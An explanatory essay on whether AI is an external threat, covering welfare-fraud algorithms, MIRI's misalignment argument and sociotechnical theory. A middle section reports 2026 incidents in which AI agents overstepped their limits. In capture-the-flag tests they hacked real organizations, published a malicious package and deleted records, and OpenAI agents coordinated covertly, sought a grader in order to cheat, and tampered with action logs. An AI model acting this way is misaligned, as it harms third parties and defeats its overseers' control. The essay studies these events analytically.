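# Is AI an external threat? How far AI systems can be separated from the societies that build and use them

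## What "external" and "separable" mean

People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat advanced AI as an external threat, something that acts on society from outside and that governments must contain or police at a boundary. Critics reply that firms, markets and public agencies build, run and use AI, so rules that treat it as a machine from outside miss much of the danger. Defenders of outside oversight answer that investigators can still isolate, test and audit parts of these arrangements, and that this work remains essential. The disagreement affects whether a regulator examines software before its release, the organization that uses it, or both. It is also partly verbal, because different writers mean different things by "external" and "separable".

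### Where the AI ends and the agency begins

*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) argues that when a welfare office uses an algorithm to look for fraud, fairness does not depend on the algorithm alone. It also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. US states are now introducing similar checks, spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to look for errors in food-aid applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

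Amsterdam tried such a tool and then, unusually, gave journalists access to it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker picks out those that deserve investigation. It trained the software on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the software computed a risk score from 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. Every application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit their home.

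City officials treated the AI as ending once it produced a score. *Researchworthiness*, their public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, says that the algorithm "only advises". One enforcement employee then checks whether the application really deserves investigation, a second investigates it, and an employee of another department makes the final decision. But the software had learned from earlier investigators' judgments what counts as "worth investigating", and its scores had no effect on anyone until an employee acted on them.

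Official definitions leave unclear whether the people who work with an AI system are part of it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most official definitions back to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. In 2019 an OECD expert group defined an AI system by three elements: sensors, an "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs, and actuators, which act on the world. A strict reading excludes a program that produces credit scores, because the program has no actuator. However, the group's diagram allows sensors and actuators to be human, which makes the bank employee who refuses a loan part of the AI system. The Amsterdam enforcement employee is likewise either a user of the AI or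 one of its components, depending on the reading.

Sun and colleagues draw a clearer distinction between models and AI systems. A **model** consists of trained parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and their architecture (the computational structure that uses those numbers). An **AI system** is one or more models together with the software, tools, data and safeguards through which people use them. They wrote these definitions for neural networks, the technology behind chatbots. Smart Check used a simpler, more readable algorithm called an "explainable boosting machine", but the distinction still applies. The learned scoring function is the model, while the threshold of 0.56 and the feeds from the city's databases belong to the AI system.

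A Chinese court relied on the difference between a model and the system around it when it convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the developers, not the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the output. The surrounding system can also change the risk a model poses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that connecting an unchanged model to operational systems gives it new opportunities to act directly, although people may also act on the outputs of a model without such connections.

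A **developer** builds a model or an AI system, and a **deployer** puts it to use. Amsterdam was both. In Denmark, the roles are split. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms to the specifications of ATP, which works on the country's benefit system. The broadest term, **sociotechnical system**, covers the people, organizations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. When an Amsterdam resident loses two weeks to a needless investigation, the sociotechnical system has produced that outcome.

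An agency's account of its AI use can depend on where it draws the line between software and staff. In October 2026 a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation. The department answered that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). In a letter to MPs, however, DWP credited a machine learning model with identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests for advance payments, which its agents then reviewed and rejected. It is also testing a model that helps select claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. These statements are compatible only because of the word "directly", since a member of staff stands between the software and each decision.

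According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical article, New York's child-protection agency draws a similar line but goes further, holding that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritize cases for employees to review. That inference is weak because the ranking determines which families employees look at first, and employees may trust it too much. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, treats flaws in a fraud-detection model and examiners' over-reliance on its risk scores as distinct problems and wants audits to cover both.

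### Three claims in one word

People who call AI "external" may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false. The claim about **origin** is that the danger comes from outside society. The claim about **boundary** is that someone can draw a line around the AI and deal with what lies inside it. The claim about **position** is that the overseer stands outside what it oversees. In this last sense, external oversight means checks by a body that the developer or deployer does not control.

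Smart Check in May 2022 was separable only in the sense that it had a clear boundary. It was a scoring function with 15 inputs, which the city's analysts could run on applications to count its errors. The danger came entirely from within the city, whose staff had chosen the goal, supplied the training records and built the software. The analysts were insiders too, since they worked for the city.

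A South African case illustrates only the question of position. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) recounts how the High Court found the automated vetting behind a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed. The court was outside the agency that ran the grant, but the state itself had introduced the vetting. A court can make such a ruling without separating the software from the agency's rules, because it can strike down the whole method of deciding who receives money.

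Origin is the hardest of the three to find in a pure form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, where humans use AI to do harm; misalignment, where AI systems pursue the wrong goals; and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems. Only misalignment looks much like a danger from outside, and even there people built the system. The strongest candidate for an external origin is a misaligned model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and pursues aims that nobody gave it. Yet its copies might sit inside thousands of ordinary programs, where no one could separate them from the rest of the software, and the developer's own staff might be the only people with the records to study it.

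Anyone who claims that a danger comes from outside also needs to specify what it is outside of. In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took its online services down as a precaution. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. According to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026), he did not specify whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government has not named the culprits. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the country's cyber security agency describes recent attacks in general as a combination of human attackers, AI models and software that links the models to conventional hacking tools. Such an attack can come from outside a department without coming from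 outside society. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that European legislation sometimes locates the source of risk in the capabilities of the most advanced models and sometimes in market settings, so lawmakers have not been consistent either.

Economists use **externality** in a different sense, to mean a cost that falls on third parties who had no part in the transaction. If a data center depletes a town's water supply and neither the operator nor its customers pay for the loss, the town bears an externality. *Expert Assessment* (2025) uses the word this way when it warns that corporate secrecy can conceal AI's environmental externalities. A firm at the center of an economy can impose externalities on its neighbors, so AI's externalities are not evidence that AI is foreign to society, that anyone can isolate it, or that its overseers are independent.

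### Three tests of separability

The boundary claim most needs to be made precise, because a boundary drawn on paper may be useless in practice. **Separability** is the degree to which an investigator can describe, test and correct a part without also examining the rest of the system. It is closely related to Herbert Simon's near-decomposability, in which interactions are strong within parts and weak between them. A pocket calculator is highly separable. One can state what it does, check its sums and replace a faulty chip without knowing who will use it. Smart Check shows how a system can be separable in one of these three respects but not in another.

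*Can the part be described alone?* Most of it can. The city disclosed the 15 inputs, the threshold and several versions of the model, and the journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how the software would score that person. The exception was the label the software predicted, "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its procedure for labelling past cases was open to subjective interpretation, so nobody could know what a high score meant without knowing how Amsterdam's investigators had judged those cases.

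*Can it be tested alone?* Partly. The city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022 and had human experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The test needed those experts to establish who had been flagged in error. It also needed a decision about what fairness means. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first model, from the numbers of applicants rightly flagged (TP), wrongly flagged (FP) and rightly left alone (TN):

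| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the second, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The software's properties could not determine which measure to use, so the city had to choose. It chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly across groups.

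*Can it be corrected alone?* The analysts seemed at first to have corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and they did the opposite for the remaining applicants. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But when the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although its purpose was to reduce them. The city stopped the pilot that November.

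Lighthouse Reports could not determine what caused this reversal, so it would be premature to blame the surrounding agency. A threshold set too low plausibly explains the excess of investigations, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of beneficiaries. A higher threshold would have corrected that. The change in who was wrongly flagged has no such simple explanation, and chance may have played some part in a pilot of this size. The pilot does show that a model that had passed its test outside the daily work of the office failed the same test inside it.

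Parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting meant as a correction widened that difference. The city had not checked for this. Some trade-offs of this kind are mathematically unavoidable. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, removing a disparity on one measure of fairness creates one on another.

A repair can also leave the faulty part of a system unchanged. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after its developer, OpenAI, added disclosures for users, but Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have remained embedded in the model.

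### The two positions

The strongest case for treating AI as embedded in society holds that the risks regulators fear are not contained in the AI systems they want to inspect. Misra and Mitra (2024), in *Navigating AI Safety*, argue that seeing AI as an independent, intelligent being has led to too much emphasis on technical rules, when most if not all of AI's effects, good and bad, arise from its interaction with other systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point about security, arguing that risks emerge from how a model's capabilities interact with attackers' behavior and real-world weaknesses, and are not inherent in the capabilities themselves. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a text they have since revised to cover AI agents, go further. They argue that when a company lets an AI agent execute contracts or sort patients by urgency,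 the software's design also allocates powers, duties and chances to contest a decision. On that view, part of the institution now exists as software, so the line between the machine and the institution has begun to disappear.

The opposing case accepts that outcomes depend on the whole system but holds that its parts can still be inspected. Smart Check provides evidence for this side too. Outside journalists found the bias against parents through tests that the city ran for them on its own data, without first needing a theory of the Dutch welfare state. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, to have a benchmark for the software, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Accountability is another reason to examine the parts separately. If every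 harm is attributed to the sociotechnical system as a whole, each organization in it can blame the others, and an agency like New York's can cite the presence of human staff as a reason to keep its algorithms from view.

Most authors combine the two. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) urges governments to attend to the infrastructure AI depends on, such as chips, energy and capital, but also calls safety and accuracy requirements on individual AI systems "indispensable". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) asks for assessments of both model behavior and how AI systems interact and affect human institutions.

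Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, likewise want developers to pair tests of models with an analysis of hazards in the organization that runs them. They drew the boundary of their own study at the edge of the AI company because they judged that including the rest of society would make the analysis too diffuse to yield actionable requirements. They add that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly have described the system differently and listed different hazards.

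## The claim that AI acts on society as an outside agent

Amsterdam's welfare software served a goal that city officials had chosen, and it stopped flagging people when the officials ended the pilot. Those who describe AI as an outside agent are usually thinking instead of future systems, which they expect to pursue aims that nobody chose and to carry them out without human institutions. They conclude that governments should treat such systems as rivals rather than products.

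### The argument and its metaphors

The best-known version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that companies want AI that can finish long, complicated projects, and that only a system that keeps steering toward the same result can do this reliably, because unexpected events disrupt plans. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behavior, meaning only that an AI "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it wants or feels anything. For example, the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win, changing its plans whenever an opponent blocks them.

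Developers write a learning algorithm that then produces the network, so they cannot write a goal into it directly. MIRI therefore describes AIs as "grown". Developers may pick a goal that leaves out something people care about, which is a failure of outer alignment. Training may also fail to instil the goal they picked, which is a failure of inner alignment and, for MIRI, the more basic problem. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped leading them to good food once they invented junk food. Training may likewise leave an AI pursuing a stand-in for what its developers wanted.

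An AI could therefore come into conflict with people without any malice. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to reach it if nobody shuts it down, changes the goal or withholds resources, so anyone who might do these things becomes an obstacle. MIRI adds that not knowing the goal is no reason for reassurance, because most goals that a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at everything) could have would be very bad for people. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Lawfare quotes the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers are already creating AIs that do things "nobody asked for and nobody wanted".

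To explain how software without a body could be a threat, Holden Karnofsky asks readers of his blog Cold Takes to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He argues that a large set of disembodied AIs deserves the same worry. The comparison is good on numbers and means, but it assumes the AIs' independence, which is part of what it should prove. People on another planet would have their own food and power, while AIs run in data centers that people on Earth own, supply with electricity and can switch off.

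Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, used a milder image in a 2024 talk. According to Quartz, he said that the word "tools" no longer captures what AI can do and that people should think of it as "a new kind of digital species". Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* calls the species a metaphor, and Suleyman offered it as a way to contain the technology and keep human agency at its center.

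People who describe AI as a separate kind of being can disagree about whether to keep developing it. MIRI wants governments to halt development before the dangerous AI exists. Suleyman says the new species is already arriving and wants to contain it and make it serve people, which would allow companies like his to keep building it.

MIRI's remedy is to regulate the companies that would build a superintelligence. It does not expect anyone to bargain with the superintelligence or deter it, as the word "rival" might suggest. Even the most alarming version of the outside-agent view therefore leads to a demand to regulate human institutions, which weakens the common complaint that the view always overlooks AI's makers. MIRI does consider the makers, but mainly before they build a superintelligence, and it says much less about who should answer for the AI systems they already run.

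### Cultural technology, normal technology or societal actor

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the view that AI is an outside agent. It argues that a large model estimates which words tend to follow which in an enormous body of human writing. The result is "lossy", like a market price or a census category, because it discards most of the detail and keeps a usable summary. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The paper therefore groups models with print, markets and bureaucracies. It argues that people see agents in AI models because stories have always used fictional agents, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information, and chatbots continue that tradition.

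Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They are more interested in who loses when a summary leaves something out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, grain merchants sorted wheat into crude grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise it to a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI-assisted bureaucracy to have the same difficulty, even if no machine is hostile.

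This is a convincing account of what models are made from, but it explains less about what AI systems can do. MIRI defines goal-oriented behavior by its effects, so a model's statistical origins do not rule out such behavior. Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that enlarging the models would not turn them into agents, but they allowed that other, more agent-like systems might come. Developers have since connected these same models to tools and set them to work on a single task for hours or days. A model that summarizes human writing can still keep steering toward a result once someone gives it a task and the means to act. The objection is still right that the task has to come from somewhere, and so far people have supplied it.

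In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but spread only as fast as organizations could adapt. They argue that an AI system's power matters more than its intelligence, and that people can limit this power by familiar means such as monitoring and restricted permissions. Kroll and colleagues (2026) go further and reject risk "from AI" as a category.

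Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) take a position between these camps in *The Digital Gorilla*. They treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. An AI system qualifies only if others arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. They count a fraud-detection system as an actor, for example, when a bank freezes an account because of its output. Applying these conditions requires no view about consciousness or legal personhood. They point out that courts came to treat corporations as actors because everyone else already had to deal with them that way. Since the new actor is already inside society's institutions, they want checks and balances among all four, modeled on a constitution's separation of powers.

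The proposal avoids a stale argument about machine minds, but its criterion is too easy to meet. A traffic light meets it, because drivers arrange their behavior around the light, treat red as a decision that calls for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets because they lack clear boundaries and discrete outputs, but a traffic light has both. The analogy with corporations also fails when something goes wrong. A corporation has assets a court can seize and directors it can summon, whereas an AI system has only what its owner assigns to it. That owner is usually an enterprise, which the scheme already counts as a different actor.

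Farrell et al. and Parra-Orlandoni et al. both compare AI to bureaucracy, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether to call AI an actor. Their dispute is therefore partly about the word "actor" and partly about facts, some of which emerged in the summer of 2026.

### The test break-outs of 2026

AI companies routinely test whether their models can hack. In a typical "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during such exercises, in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing partner. It found a fourth case in August. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, the model was told in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection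 open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in these tests, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To solve its exercise, the model published a malicious package in the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security firms that scan new software. The model then used leaked credentials from one firm to enter that firm's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

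Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked outside systems until it noticed the mistake and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

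OpenAI's case was far larger. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents (models working on their own with tools) on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization, examined what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages through a shared store of software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

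Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the prescribed way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They already had a method of producing the right answers, but the paper describing the benchmark had led them to believe that an automated grader would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained improperly. They mainly hoped to find clues about this grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

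The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings about the number of messages and the sequence of events are more reliable than their findings about motives.

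### Conduct or faulty set-up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and identified two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Every one of these cases can be read either as an operational failure or as a fault in the model.

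| Case | Read as model conduct | Read as faulty set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It explained away strong signs that the internet was real | The connection was open, and the prompt set no limits on where to search |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognized a real company and attacked without checking for permission | The fictional target had a real company's name |
| Anthropic's research model | It misread the results of its own tests | The prompt said, wrongly, that there was no internet access |
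| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems | It had been unable to abort the task |
| OpenAI's agents | Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, and none alerted a human | Many tasks were impossible, and a shared store let agents communicate |

One way to choose between the readings is to run the same test on different models. Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, a difference that the shared set-up cannot explain.

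Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, changing what the model saw but not the model itself. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic added a single line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which targets were permitted stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Clearer instructions would have helped, but they would have needed repeating during a task that lasted more than ten hours.

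These percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting ordinary behavior. In the recreated exercise, an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

Accidental internet access is hard to blame for every incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic also believes that its own four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both can be true, because a break-out required a route to the internet and a model that would use it. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta,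 told Scientific American that OpenAI's kind of testing had been normal for years. He thinks models have now become capable enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI pursues aims nobody chose. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its cases, and no attempt to hide from overseers. People had chosen the goal but not the means. A model with a narrow exercise to finish looked for money and a phone number because they would help, which fits MIRI's reasoning rather well.

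The Hugging Face agents fit the theory less neatly. MIRI's argument suggests that an AI will protect its own chance of success. Yet some agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. In another exchange, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the group was already heavily involved in unauthorized hacking. This behavior is too inconsistent to look like the relentless pursuit of one alien goal. MIRI answers that early, clumsy versions of a dangerous ability lead observers to relax too soon. That may be right, but it also means that reassuring evidence from today's models counts for little against the theory, so alarming evidence should count correspondingly less in its favor.

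Training also had more influence than the phrase "grown, not crafted" might suggest. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of exercises, including impossible tasks where the model earned a reward only by giving up. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, while the released version averaged 4.1. MIRI would reply that such training changes surface behavior without instilling a deeper goal, and we can't tell from Anthropic's scores whether that is true.

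### "We made it" and "it acted alone"

People can make something that later opposes them, as states do when they recruit armies that overthrow them. AI's human origin therefore does not show that it cannot oppose people, as some who see it as part of society are tempted to argue. OpenAI's agents spent days working around restrictions that OpenAI had imposed. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, though the target was nearly always an imagined grader and hardly ever a human. The agents were opposing a rule rather than humanity, but they still intruded into Hugging Face's systems.

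Farrell and Shalizi observe that markets and bureaucracies, which are entirely human creations, regularly appear monstrous to the people they harm. A social technology can work against the society that made it, so classifying AI as one does not show that it is safe, and their argument does not assume that it does.

People made the decisions that put the models in a position to act, so it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible because the AI acted alone. It acted alone only in the sense that no person approved each step. According to the dates OpenAI gave the investigators, agents obtained administrator access to the shared software store on June 26 and were using it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store, and approved a restart of the experiments on July 7. The new message board appeared the next day.

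Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of the exercises that reward a model for accepting failure and one without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Critics of the outside-agent picture fear that talk of rogue AI lets companies avoid responsibility. Anthropic's change of mind is a test of this. In July the company blamed its operations, which people run, and TechSpot quotes it accepting a "failure of operational security". In September it shifted much of the blame to the model. This could have been an excuse, but the new explanation led to the company's own training records and to a decision that it did not attribute to any machine. Calling a model misaligned can therefore widen its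 maker's responsibility, provided that the maker discloses those records. If a company published only the model's misconduct, outsiders would be left blaming a model they could not question.

Even if AI is compared to another species, the people who keep it may still be responsible for the harm it does. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger must by law pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Punishing the tiger would not compensate anyone, and neither would punishing software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly behind the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, which may prevent a repeat but does not compensate Hugging Face.

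Scholars cited in *The Digital Gorilla* call a harder version of the problem a "responsibility gap", which arises when an AI system makes a consequential choice and no person or organization fully answers for it. Such a gap could arise if a developer, a tester and a user all took reasonable care and the model still did something none of them could have foreseen. The 2026 incidents are poor examples, because milder forms of the same faults had appeared in Anthropic's earlier reports and OpenAI had just dealt with an outage. Dividing responsibility between a developer and its testing partner may be difficult, but that is a familiar problem between contractors.

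### Whether AI could stop needing people

None of these agents could have kept running without the people who operated the computers. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some process outside their control ended their runs. The attack dwindled, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

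*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when this dependence might end. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems joined to mines, factories, power plants and robots that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to carry out human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone sooner would lose its own power supply. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

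Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Cotra believes that humanoid robots, which manufacturers already produce in the thousands, are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that smarter AI will supply the brains. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, because human hands sense and control force in ways that robots cannot yet match, and a robot that needs repair after a week is of little use in a remote mine. He gives the example of a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier, but still have not done so.

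Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he suspects that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also allows for a path without humanoid robots, in which AI directs laboratory research toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee's examples are of little use in judging that path because they all concern existing kinds of machinery, but there is also no working example of it to base a forecast on.

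An AI system could depend on people's work for decades and still act without their consent or against their wishes, much as a fraudster depends on banks. Claude Mythos 5 used an email provider, a software repository and a security firm's database, though none of their operators had agreed to help. Self-sufficiency is therefore too demanding a test of whether AI can act independently, but it is a sensible test of whether AI could survive without us.

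Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more relevant to policy. One would be an AI population sustained by a small number of people doing unskilled physical work under its direction. Lee thinks that number would be in the tens of millions, not thousands. But he agrees that an AI could in principle make all of a society's high-level decisions, and direct people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not tolerate this. However, they might give up influence gradually, for reasons that seemed good at each step.

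## Sociotechnical systems theory and its use in AI governance

Researchers who studied British coal mines around 1950 found it difficult to separate even the contribution of cutting machines and conveyor belts from that of the people around them. People who argue over whether an AI acted alone assume that they can make the same separation for AI. The researchers called the combination of people and machines a socio-technical system, and the term has since spread through accident research to AI regulators.

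### Two ways to work a coal face

Before mechanization, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole job of getting coal. Longwall mining spread dozens of men along one long face and divided the job among three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the second shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work.

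Eric Trist studied the results for the Tavistock Institute, a London research body founded largely by psychiatrists. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes a newly nationalized coal industry in which output had not kept pace with the new machinery. Absence averaged 20 percent, disputes were frequent and men were leaving for the factories. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, returned to the Yorkshire pit where he had worked. In the new Haighmoor seam, the men had revived the old way of working, but with more mechanization. Groups swapped tasks and shifts among themselves with little supervision. Absence and accidents were low, and productivity was high.

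In their 1951 study of longwall mining, Trist and Bamforth concluded that nobody could improve the work by treating the machinery and the men as separate problems, because both output and job satisfaction depended on how well the two fitted together. The regional coal board, which wanted tighter managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor groups in the paper.

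*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes in detail a later comparison of two longwall units that produced better measurements. Both units worked the same seam with the same cutting technology. In the "conventional" unit, each group did one task for its own pay, while in the "composite" unit all the men rotated among tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

| | Conventional | Composite |
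|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles running late after the coal-filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Much of the time wasted on the conventional face went to extra work that one group made for another. The men who ran the cutting machines were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out. The men who shovelled were paid by the ton and took little care to keep their roof supports out of the way of whoever moved the conveyor. The extra work was also paid, so nobody had much reason to complain. Testing the cutting machine would not have revealed the problem, because it came from how the work was divided and paid.

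The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one unit of each kind. The units differed in both pay scheme and work organization, so the figures cannot separate the effect of sharing tasks from that of sharing pay. Poorer haulage also reduced output at the conventional face, and the figures are not adjusted for this.

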